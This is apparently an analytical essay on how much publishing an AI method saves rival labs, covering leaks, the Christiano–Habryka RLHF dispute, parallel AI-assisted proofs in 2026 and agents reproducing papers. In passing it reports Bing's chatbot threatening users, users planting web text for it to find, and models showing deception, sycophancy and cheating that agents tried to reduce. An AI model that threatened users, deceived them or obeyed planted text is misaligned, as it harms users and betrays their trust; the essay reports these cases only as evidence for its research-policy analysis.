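A competitor that learns a method by hiring away a researcher has not discovered it, so someone studying whether discoveries are inevitable should exclude that case. A developer estimating the rediscovery time, T, should include it, because T is the time until the rival would have the method working by any route that doesn't depend on the disclosure.

Leaks can greatly reduce how much time sharing a method saves a rival. Suppose a rival would need 24 months on average to find a method itself and one month to rebuild it from a description. Without leaks, sharing the method would save the rival about 23 months on average. If the method would also leak after 12 months on average, the combined monthly rate of discovery and leaks is 1/24 + 1/12, or 1/8, so the first of the two happens after 8 months on average. After accounting for rebuilding time, the expected saving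 falls to about 7.7 months.

Some leaks are crimes. Toner describes an attacker who broke into OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023 and took details of how it develops its technology. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, who had taken large amounts of confidential information while working at Google, much of it about the company's AI chips. Theft counts towards T as much as gossip does, because the calculation concerns what would happen, whether or not it should.

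However, a developer can easily count leaks twice. Historical intervals, such as the one between o1 and R1, already reflect whatever the followers learned from rumors, new employees and distillation. Adding a separate leak rate to a rate based on those intervals would make the gap look too short. A developer should add a leak rate only to an estimate of how fast the rival would find the method through its own research.

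Leak rates also differ between rivals. A lab that regularly hires the developer's former staff may hear of a method within months. A foreign lab might hear less from them but try harder to break in. Since publication would reach both labs, the developer needs to estimate the leak rate for each separately.

Unlike a rival's own research, leaks are partly under the developer's control. If better security stretched the average time to a leak from 12 months to 36 in the example above, the expected gap from publishing would rise from 7.7 months to 13.8. A lab about to tighten its security will underestimate what publication gives away unless it uses the lower leak rate.

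## A disputed case: training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used to make InstructGPT, is one of the few safety methods for which people have given competing numerical estimates of what would have happened without it. Paul Christiano, who led much of its development at OpenAI, guessed his work there had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought ChatGPT alone had brought it forward by two to four months, and that ChatGPT was mostly due to RLHF.

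### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

RLHF is useful when people can recognize good behavior but can't easily write down a rule for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The reward model learned to give each clip a score, r, that predicted their choices:

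chance of preferring clip A to clip B = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

If two clips have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one, and a one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring clip to 73%. The robot or game player then practiced to raise its score, while contractors kept comparing new clips to keep the reward model accurate. People judged less than 1% of what the program did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

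Christiano and colleagues write that they followed "the same basic approach" as two studies from 2012 and 2014, which had tried it on much simpler tasks. The paper's main contribution was to make the approach work with large neural networks.

Language took longer. Christiano tried a version with a language model in mid-2017, but the results didn't justify a larger attempt. He then hoped to finish one in the first half of 2018, which turned out to be far too optimistic. OpenAI published its first results in September 2019, when Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. They subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score:

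R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives to a piece of text, ρ is the probability the original model gives to it, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model can learn to write incoherent text that scores well. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations of a story to the original model's 86% of the time. Summaries were harder, and even with 60,000 comparisons the model mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article.

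Ziegler and colleagues also released code, a small trained model and some of the comparisons, so rivals had a working example more than three years before ChatGPT. OpenAI improved the method in 2020 and then used it for InstructGPT. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that his team built it on GPT-3.5, a stronger model that had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

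### A few days or $10 billion

Two months later, Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He argued that RLHF had mattered little to AI companies' income so far, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. RLHF would matter more as models improved, but by then others would have been increasingly certain to develop it. In a footnote added later, he made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

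Habryka replied that he was "very confused". He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. He also denied that others were bound to have done the work. A year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, he wrote, and no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which he excluded because many of its staff came from OpenAI. (The interval was actually about two and a half years, which helps his argument.)

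Habryka also recalled that people working on RLHF used to defend their work by saying it might well not happen without them. If that was true, they couldn't take full credit for the benefits and then dismiss the side effects as something others would have caused anyway. Christiano answered that he had always expected RLHF to be "done sooner or later", and that doing it early was valuable because researchers could start on the harder problems sooner. On his account, both the benefit and the harm come from having the method earlier.

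Christiano wanted to treat the $10 billion in the same way, by asking how much investment ChatGPT had moved and "how far forward in time". Habryka's figure is like gross leakage, because it counts the money as if nobody would otherwise have invested it. Christiano thought people were badly underestimating language models and would have realized this anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, three and a half months after ChatGPT. Having $10 billion three and a half months early is roughly like having an extra $2.9 billion for one year. If investors would otherwise have waited three years, it would be like having an extra $30 billion for one year.

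Christiano asked how much money was going into AI altogether. Habryka guessed $200–500 billion in 2023, including internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft, which made $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he would probably agree with that. But the percentage depends on a total that neither of them knew well. Another commenter thought the major companies could usefully spend only about $50 billion between them, and $10 billion would be 20% of that.

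The two men also estimated how much sooner artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, would arrive:

| What brings AGI forward | Whose estimate | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| 2–5% more investment in a single year | Christiano | Less than 1 week |
| 2–5% more total investment | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
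| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's estimate was higher mainly because he expected the money ChatGPT attracted to go more directly into building AGI, and he guessed that this made the money three to five times as effective as other AI investment. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between Google and Microsoft much worse. He said his answer wasn't "enormously far away" from Christiano's, which is fair because both estimates were rough. Their disagreement had looked fundamental at first, but the nearest ends of their final ranges were only a factor of two apart. Habryka later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after an analyst called ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer product in history.

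Some of the acceleration might be temporary. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, an October 2023 interview with Patel, Christiano guessed that if AI progress slowed by a year, researchers would later make up half to two thirds of the lost time by finding the easy improvements faster. If the same is true in reverse, a 12-week acceleration would eventually shrink to between four and six weeks.

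A developer can't use any of these figures as the gap for a method, because they measure when AGI arrives, whereas the gap measures how much sooner one rival uses one technique. If a technique is a small part of what AGI requires, a rival could get it two years early and still bring AGI forward by only a few days.

### Would others have done it?

Groups outside OpenAI were also applying the idea to language. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) described a similar method in the same month as Ziegler and colleagues. The group, from universities in Germany and Israel, trained a reward model on people's ratings of 2,500 news summaries and used reinforcement learning to produce summaries that scored well. People rated the results above those of the best existing systems. Ouyang and colleagues list other groups that had used human feedback for dialogue, translation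 and storytelling.

This is strong evidence that someone else would have thought of RLHF for language, but weaker evidence that someone would soon have used it to build a general assistant. Böhm and colleagues worked on one narrow task, and left the language model inside their reward model unchanged partly because adjusting it would have taken too much computing power. They also published two years after Christiano and colleagues, so we can't tell from their work what would have happened without the 2017 paper.

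Habryka said he would be more impressed by RLHF teams at organizations with no close link to Christiano's. DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT came out, so Habryka was wrong that only OpenAI and Anthropic had built such a system. But Sparrow isn't the independent case he was asking for, because DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper, and Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's team for applying RLHF to language models, had moved to DeepMind and helped develop Sparrow.

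Christiano's example was Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who he thought would have built RLHF "or something else equally good" without Christiano. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too and might have stopped if someone had persuaded him that RLHF was speeding up commercialization. Schulman later told Patel that he moved his team to language models after seeing GPT-3, which supports part of Christiano's story. But he did so at OpenAI, where colleagues had already spent years on RLHF, so nobody can tell what he would have built without their work.

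Any rival that could train a model like GPT-3 could also have afforded RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues report that the final RLHF training run for their largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3 itself. They hired about 40 contractors to provide the feedback. But few labs had a model like GPT-3 before 2022. That may explain much of the delay Habryka pointed to, since a lab without a strong language model had little reason to build an RLHF system for one.

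The delay is also hard to interpret because the method was public throughout. A lab that ignores a published technique for three years probably wouldn't have invented it any faster, so the rediscovery time was probably long, as Habryka believed. But the lab also took more than three years to use the published version, and the gap is only the difference between the two times. Habryka's evidence suggests that OpenAI's papers did little to speed up most of its competitors before they saw from ChatGPT what the method was worth.

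### What rivals would have used instead

A rival that lacks a method will use the best substitute it has, so the developer should count only the method's advantage over that substitute. In the earlier example, a method was worth $5 million a month to a rival, the expected gap was 11 months, and the marginal leakage was about $55 million. If the rival already has a substitute that provides $4 million of that monthly benefit, the leakage falls to $11 million.

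Substitutes also affect how hard rivals search. Christiano thought that if other labs never adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder alternatives worked just as well. A rival with a good substitute may take years to find the original method but loses little by waiting. The worse the substitute, the more the rival loses each month and the more reason it has to look. A developer that estimates the rediscovery time and the value of the method separately can miss this connection and overestimate the leakage.

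The best measurements for RLHF come from OpenAI, where Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate contractors' answers. OpenAI's contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers about 73% of the time. They preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. Training GPT-3 on two public collections of tasks with instructions, which needed no new human feedback, worked slightly worse than imitation.

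So imitation was a real substitute, but "nearly as well" overstates how well the version OpenAI tested worked. A determined rival could have done better. Schulman told Patel that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come "pretty close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning, by having people repeatedly correct the model's answers and training it on the corrections. He added that this would have been "non-trivial", and that one round of training on human-written answers probably wouldn't have been enough.

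Christiano relied partly on a comparison of two models that OpenAI sold in 2022. Text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate answers that people rated highly, while text-davinci-003 was trained with the full RLHF procedure. He thought the difference was real but modest. One commenter on his post, who used the models most days, agreed that the big improvement had come earlier, between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, but another found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation than text-davinci-002. The comparison also slightly understates the effect of RLHF, because text-davinci-002 had learned from human ratings too. One commenter counted its training as a kind of reinforcement learning, and without RLHF that training method might not have been available either.

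In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing that insulted and threatened some users. Habryka saw this as evidence for his side. Relying on guesses by the writer Gwern Branwen, he argued that Microsoft had spent a few months training the chatbot with the best available alternative to RLHF, and that the result was "economically unviable". If that is right, the alternative failed to prevent alarming answers. OpenAI's comparisons barely measured these, though a company can lose more from a few of them than it gains from many slightly better answers.

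But Bing differed from ChatGPT in other ways. It searched the web, so users could plant text for it to find. One commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, citing repetition that earlier models without RLHF did not show. Microsoft also kept the chatbot online after limiting the length of conversations. Schulman recalls that OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, the model family behind Bing's chatbot, sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs" even though the company trained them with its main reinforcement learning setup for following instructions. An unhinged chatbot is therefore weak evidence that its developer left out RLHF.

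By 2026, developers were combining several techniques in "post-training", the training they give a model after it has learned to predict text. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026) compares two models completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model without post-training drifts to other politicians, while Tülu 3, which has had it, answers directly. The lecture credits RLHF with making ChatGPT easier to use through better format and style. But Tülu 3's developers used imitation as well as preference data and reinforcement learning, so the example can't show how much RLHF contributed.

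Some developers now use direct preference optimization, which trains a model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Its inventors derived it in 2023 from the mathematics of RLHF, so although it looks like the substitute Christiano had in mind, it might not have existed without RLHF. Its popularity now is therefore weak evidence of what rivals could have used in 2022.

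### How much the product mattered

Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy for the public to use and because people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought a version trained only on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, partly because he thought it gave OpenAI much finer control over what the model said, including keeping it from saying controversial things.

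ChatGPT's rapid growth showed that the product mattered a great deal, as Habryka had argued, but not how much of its success was due to the training and how much to the interface. Schulman's account suggests that the two weren't fully separate. Contractors found it hard to judge whether a model had completed a piece of text helpfully, but they had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation. The chat format therefore produced better feedback, which gave the model a more coherent personality and made it better at recognizing its own limits. A developer who put a chat window on an older model, or used RLHF without the chat format, would have missed part of that improvement.

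It is also unclear how long another product like ChatGPT would have taken to appear. Google had already built chatbots, although Schulman remembers them as better suited to entertainment than to practical work such as fixing code. Christiano told Patel that without ChatGPT there was "a reasonable chance" of a similar splash with GPT-4, and failing that with GPT-4.5. This is plausible if OpenAI had merely kept ChatGPT private, but less convincing if RLHF had not existed, because OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-4 too.

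OpenAI made separate decisions to develop RLHF, publish it, use it in its own models and release a free chatbot, but people in this dispute tend to treat them as one. Most of the effect Habryka described came from the chatbot, which would have attracted the same users and investors even if OpenAI had never published a paper on human feedback. A lab that plans to release a product either way should exclude the product's effect when it estimates what publishing the method would give away.

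## When rivals search with the same AI models

People discovered everything described so far, except some of the software flaws. By 2026 researchers were using AI models for much of their searching, which affects the rediscovery rate in two ways. A lab can look into far more questions when a model does the work in hours, so each question is more likely to be answered soon. Labs that use the same model or similar ones also tend to find the same things, as open-source maintainers noticed when duplicate bug reports began arriving on the same day.

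### One talk, one model, two proofs

In July 2026 two teams used the same AI model to solve the same problem in quantum cryptography, and submitted their papers hours apart. The problem concerned unclonable encryption, which relies on the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message should not be able to split it into two parts that let two people each read the message once they learn the key. If the message is a single bit, the two people can agree on a guess beforehand and be right half the time, so a good scheme keeps their chance of both being right close to 50%. Anne Broadbent and Sébastien Lord introduced the modern version of the problem in 2019. The schemes that followed were inefficient, relied on extra assumptions or gave weaker protection.

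Earlier that month, a speaker at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley asked whether a scheme could avoid all of these drawbacks. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, both heard the question. Ragavan had tried and failed to solve it a couple of years earlier. Each now used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released. Ragavan ran it in two-hour stretches, checking its progress and redirecting it when needed. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth, of the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB), used a system built at UCLA that helps models propose and criticize solutions.

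Ananth and Sahai submitted their paper at 10:35 a.m. California time on 23 July, and Ragavan's followed 3 hours and 18 minutes later. According to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, neither team knew of the other. One of Ananth's students, a friend of Ragavan's, noticed the overlap before either paper was public.

The results were nearly the same. In both schemes, the key is a random choice from a standard family of quantum measurements, and the message determines what result that measurement will give. With 20 qubits (quantum bits), Ragavan's scheme limits the two receivers to a 50.05% chance of both reading the message. Ananth and Sahai's original scheme, which has about half as many possible keys, limits them to 50.07%. *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates* (Ragavan, 2026) describes Ananth and Sahai's construction and proof as "essentially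 identical" to Ragavan's, apart from the proof of one intermediate step.

The teams later merged their papers. In *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption*, Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai (2026) describe their conversations with the model as "concurrent and independent". They also say their methods for directing it drew partly on the UCLA system and on a prompt OpenAI had published two weeks earlier for a proof of a different conjecture.

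If Ananth and Sahai had kept their proof secret, Ragavan would still have submitted his that afternoon, so their disclosure saved him no time. But the two discoveries were only partly independent, because both teams had taken the question from the same talk, just as a capable new model came out. The problem had been open since 2019, and Ragavan had given up on it until he heard the talk. The 3 hours and 18 minutes are therefore a poor guide to how long a second discoverer usually takes. The case became news because of the coincidence, so, like the historians' lists of multiples, it also can't show how often a second discoverer turns up.

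A third group's experience suggests that the choice of model mattered. Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi had the idea for this general family of schemes in May, and Botteron had already co-written a paper on a closely related scheme. They used the free and Plus versions of GPT-5.5 and the free version of Gemini 3.5 for parts of the work. *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption* (2026) gives only partial guarantees for the scheme that Ragavan proved secure. These specialists had a two-month head start but got less far on this question than two teams with a newer model. This wasn't a controlled comparison, since they were also pursuing other results and did much of the research themselves.

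### What a shared model does to the odds

The security site Post-Quantum discussed the case in an essay called *When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used*. The title is good advice for anyone checking a result, because two people who rely on the same model may both repeat its mistakes. A shared model also matters to a developer estimating how long rediscovery would take, because a rival who can use the same model is more likely to find the same method, whether or not a statistician would call the discoveries independent.

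An example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose one in ten research problems is easy for a model, which solves those on 80% of attempts and the rest on only 1%. Someone who picks a problem at random and has the model try it once has an 8.9% chance of success. If a developer does this and the model succeeds, the chance that the problem is easy rises from 10% to 90%. A rival that gives the same model the same problem then has a 72% chance of solving it on the first attempt.

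The effect on the gap is just as large. Suppose the rival tries once a month, could rebuild a disclosed method in one month, and would find the method useful for five years. If the developer treats the problem as typical, it will estimate the gap at about 40 months. Taking its own easy success into account lowers the estimate to 4.7 months. Nearly all of those 4.7 months come from the 10% chance that the problem is hard and the developer was lucky.

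The number of attempts matters too. If the developer had run the model 100 times and only one run had worked, the problem would almost certainly be hard, and the expected gap would be about 44 months. A developer whose model found a method therefore has weak evidence that a rival's model will soon find it, unless the developer also knows how often its own model failed.

Labs that use the same model also share its blind spots. If the model never produces a certain kind of idea, ten labs that rely on it might all miss a method that one of them might have found with different tools. So when everyone searches with the same model, many people should tend to find some methods at once, while other methods go undiscovered for a long time.

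### Two labs and one theorem

Competing AI labs mostly use their own internal models, so they are less alike than Ragavan and Sahai's teams were. A closer comparison came on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant formulated in 1979. A computer using only addition and multiplication can calculate the determinant of a square grid of numbers in relatively few steps. The proofs show that it cannot do the same for the permanent, another quantity calculated from the grid.

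Anthropic's result is slightly stronger than OpenAI's. For a grid with n rows, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)), where c is a positive constant, while OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3 (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, thinks the techniques look similar. 张 (2026), in the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, writes that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

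That report puts the releases about four hours apart, while *Ook OpenAI publiceert mogelijk bewijs voor VP ≠ VNP* (2026), from the Dutch news site WATTBA, puts them more than five hours apart. Neither figure shows how far apart the discoveries were. According to WATTBA, OpenAI's change log dates its result to 6 November, 17 days before either company published. If that date is right, OpenAI had the theorem before Anthropic's release, though the release may have prompted OpenAI to publish that day. The press accounts give no such date for Claude's proof, so they don't show which lab was first.

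For those 17 days, anyone judging from publications would have thought OpenAI had no proof. When AI can produce results faster than labs publish them, a developer should probably assume a higher chance that a rival already has the method and is keeping quiet.

Anthropic may still have helped OpenAI earlier. WATTBA also reports that OpenAI's paper cites a Claude result from October for one of its methods. If OpenAI needed that result, it went from reading about it to proving the theorem in at most about five weeks. Anthropic's November release would then have saved OpenAI no time, but its October release might have saved considerable time. The citation also makes it harder to tell whether the proofs are similar because different labs' models naturally take similar routes or because OpenAI's model built on Claude's work.

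The labs had already released another pair of results on the same day. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that on 26 October both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old assumption about how long some basic logic problems must take to solve. OpenAI published its result along with others, including one on the Kakeya conjecture in geometry. Both companies had spoken to the journal *Science*, so they may have known of each other's plans or agreed on the date, as the two inoculation prompting groups did. The shared date is therefore weak evidence that they made the discovery at the same time.

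### From theorems to safety methods

These mathematical problems were unusually well suited to AI because each had a precise statement and a program called Lean could check the main proofs. Some safety problems are almost as well suited, because researchers can measure a failure and see whether a change reduces it.

AI agents already do well on such problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

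A measurement makes rediscovery faster because AI agents can try many ideas, keep the ones that improve the score and build on them, without anyone knowing in advance which ideas are good. A rival that sees the same failure in its own models can run the same kind of search if it has a similar test and enough computing power. It may well find an equally good fix, though a method that works on small models might not work on the most capable ones.

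Agents are much worse at judging research ideas that nobody has tested. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) had models choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs labeled by experts. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would do that well about one time in 25, so the models may have had almost no ability to pick the better proposal. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

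Without a good measurement, a lab still depends on people to decide which ideas deserve months of work. More agents can't speed that up much until the agents can tell a promising direction from a poor one. Developers should therefore expect rivals to rediscover a fix for a well-measured failure sooner than a new way of thinking about a vague one. I put considerable weight on this difference, although the evidence is indirect because neither study tested whether a second lab would find the same method.

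Publishing a good test for a failure could therefore lead rivals to fixes sooner, even if the developer keeps its own fix secret, because the test turns a vague problem into one that agents can work on. That may be an excellent reason to publish the test, since more labs would then fix the failure, but the developer should include this effect when it estimates leakage.

A rival that fixes the same failure doesn't necessarily gain the same capability. Its agents might reduce cheating as much as inoculation prompting does, but by removing the flawed training examples instead of learning from them. Disclosure would then still give that rival the ability to use those examples. Conversely, a rival that hasn't fixed the failure may already have the extra capability when the developer publishes the safety method, because labs also direct agents at capability itself, which is often easier to measure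 than safety.

### When only one lab has the better model

Rivals can't repeat a search if it needed a model they don't have. *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough* (Wright, 2026) reports that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an unreleased model it described as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". This shows that a lab may be searching with a much stronger model than outsiders can use. The result is a poor example of independent discovery, though, because OpenAI had heard rumors of progress elsewhere, and *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) raises "troubling questions" about how the company did it.

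Such a lead sets a minimum for the gap. Suppose a rival needs six months to obtain a model as good as the developer's, and no weaker model or human researcher could find the method. If the rival could rebuild a disclosed version in one month, the gap is at least five months, even if its new model would find the method on the first day. A developer should therefore ask which model made the discovery and when its rivals will have a comparable one.

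The wait can also end suddenly. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a staff member asking Claude in August to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. An unreleased version of Claude failed, although it improved a longstanding bound on a related problem. By late November, as Aaronson notes, Anthropic had released a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. Anyone who had assumed a constant monthly chance of success, and estimated it from the August failure, would have expected a much longer wait. A rival's failure to find a method is weaker evidence that the method is hard to find if the rival is about to get a better model.

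Once a strong model is on sale, even small teams can use it. On the day of the two VP ≠ VNP releases, three researchers posted a solution to a decades-old problem about finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. They credited the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra and reported "minimal human intellectual intervention".

### Someone has to ask

A rival also has to give its model the right question. Ananth told Scientific American that when someone mentions an open problem now, "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it". In the unclonable encryption case, Ragavan had the skill to direct the search and could use the model, but he returned to the problem only after hearing it mentioned in the talk.

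The rediscovery time is therefore the time before the rival takes up the question plus the time it then needs to answer it. Suppose that each used to average 12 months, for a total of 24. If AI cuts the time needed to answer the question to half a month, the total falls only to 12.5 months, 12 of which pass before the rival takes up the question. Agents that choose their own research questions might shorten that wait too, but the *TASTE* results suggest that they don't yet choose safety questions well.

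This makes a partial disclosure more revealing than it used to be. In the example, a developer that announces its result but not its method removes the 12-month wait, because the rival now knows which question to ask. The rival's model then needs only half a month to answer it. Before AI sped up the research, the rival would still have had a year of work to do after the same announcement. Keeping the method secret after announcing the result may therefore protect much less than a developer expects, at least for problems that the rival's models can solve.

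A model can sometimes find a result that nobody asked it for. Claude improved the bound while working on a different, harder problem. A rival investigating one failure might likewise come across a method for another, so a developer shouldn't assume that rivals will miss a method because they aren't looking for it.

### Testing models on withheld results

Researchers could measure part of this directly by testing whether a model can rediscover a result published after its training data ends. They would give the model only the question, block its access to the internet and count how often it succeeds. Botteron and colleagues' partial results hint at what such a test might show for older models, but a proper test would give every model the same instructions and computing power.

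Keeping the answer away from the model is difficult. The first scheme that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proposed to Ananth and Sahai was essentially one that Broadbent and her collaborators had published earlier in the year. Ananth recognized it only just before he and Sahai posted their paper. The model might have worked the scheme out independently, or it might have picked it up from the literature. To rule out the second explanation, testers would have to make sure the model had not seen the published paper or any earlier drafts or talks that contained the main idea.

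The people running the test can also give the answer away. In Ragavan's first few rounds, the model kept producing proofs that were too weak, mostly with one family of techniques. He pushed it to look for a simpler kind of argument, and it found the complete proof in the sixth round. A test without such guidance would underestimate what a skilled rival could achieve, but a tester who already knows the answer may unintentionally guide the model toward it and overestimate the rival's chances. One solution is to have experts who haven't seen the result guide the model.

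HoF-Bench, the test in which ten models looked for known software flaws, resembles this design, but it gave the models the files that contained the flaws. A test of research methods would give a similar head start by supplying the question. Its success rate would therefore help a developer estimate how quickly a rival could answer the question, but not how long the rival would take to think of it.

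## How fast a disclosed method is rebuilt

Reimplementation time, R, is how long a rival needs to get a disclosed method working in its own models. It is easier to study than rediscovery time because it starts on a public date. Researchers can also give people or AI agents a published paper and see how much of the work they can rebuild.

In known cases, rivals have taken from a few days to about two years to rebuild a disclosed method. Much of the difference comes from how much the developer disclosed, how large the system was and whether the rival had enough computing power.

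### From the news to the weights

| What the developer discloses | What a rival gets | What the rival still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The news that something works | Proof that the problem has a solution | Find a method |
| The idea | An approach to pursue | Work out the steps, then build and test them |
| The recipe | The steps, and most of the settings | Write the code, fill in missing details, train a model |
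| The code | A working version | Adapt it, collect data, train a model |
| The data | The examples the model learned from | Train a model |
| The weights (the model's learned numbers) | The finished model | Nothing, if it only wants that model |

Companies that release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, often withhold part of how they made them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for models that come with their training data and code. The distinction matters to a rival that wants to use a method in its own, larger model, because downloading another company's weights doesn't add the method to that model.

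In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how much released materials help by asking four AI agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 machine learning papers from a 2025 conference. The agents had each paper and whatever its authors had released with it. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and weights, and 27% of those without weights, where it had to train the model itself. No agent reproduced more than 15% of the papers without code.

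Each group contained different papers, so some of the drop may come from the kind of research people publish without code. The agents also gave up early, using only 29% of their computing budget on average in failed attempts, and a lab that badly wanted a method wouldn't stop there. None of the four agents used one of the strongest closed models. The percentages are decent evidence that code shortens a rebuild, but they can't be converted into months.

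### What the paper leaves out

Even a careful paper omits things its authors know. Some are settings, such as how fast the model should learn or how the researchers filtered their data. To build *PaperBench*, a test of whether agents can replicate AI research, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had to supplement each of the 20 papers with clarifications from the original authors. Salunkhe and colleagues could get an experiment's computing needs directly from the paper in only 20 of their 100 cases. They also cite Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162.

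Failed attempts are harder to recover, because papers mostly describe what worked. A lab that tried a dozen versions of a method knows which eleven to avoid, and its rival may have to try several of them again. The research group Epoch AI notes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies some way behind the leaders, still spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. If other labs' publications told them everything they needed, they could skip much of that. (Some of those experiments presumably test their own new ideas, so the spending overstates the cost of copying.)

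How fast a rival can rebuild a method also depends on infrastructure, meaning the software and habits that keep thousands of chips working on one model for weeks. This knowledge is tied more to a team than to a particular method, and a rival that already trains large models has its own version. Two labs can therefore need very different amounts of work to rebuild a method from the same paper.

Replication skill varies too. The most common mistake by Salunkhe's agents, made in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a fairly small model specifically to rebuild papers, and it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not seen in training. Models can apparently learn to fill in what a paper omits, so estimates of R based on past cases may soon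 be too long.

### An announcement on its own

Suppose a rival would need 12 months on average to find a method, and then hears only that somebody has made it work. If the news triples the rival's monthly chance of finding it, the average wait falls to 4 months, saving the rival 8 months. If the developer also published the details, and the rival could rebuild the method from them in one month, the rival would save only about 3 months more.

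In general, if an announcement multiplies the rediscovery rate λ by m, the expected loss is:

months lost = (1 − 1/m) / λ

Tripling a rival's rate of discovery always cuts the average wait by two thirds. That saves the rival 2 months on a method it would have found in 3 months, but 24 months on one it would have needed 3 years to find. An announcement therefore saves rivals the most time on methods that nobody else was close to finding, which are also the methods a developer is likely to be proudest of.

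The factor of three is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the real factor, which surely differs between methods. Epoch AI calls the speedup from knowing that something is possible a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that a second man broke only weeks after the first. Its best-documented example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind presented the results in late 2020 and published the full method on 15 July 2021. The same day, a small academic team published RoseTTAFold, a system it had built in about seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2.

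However, the academics had more than DeepMind's announcement to work from, if less than the full idea. They knew some high-level features of the design, but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. The case shows that a rival may get most of a method's benefit before the full method is published, and publication then adds only the rest.

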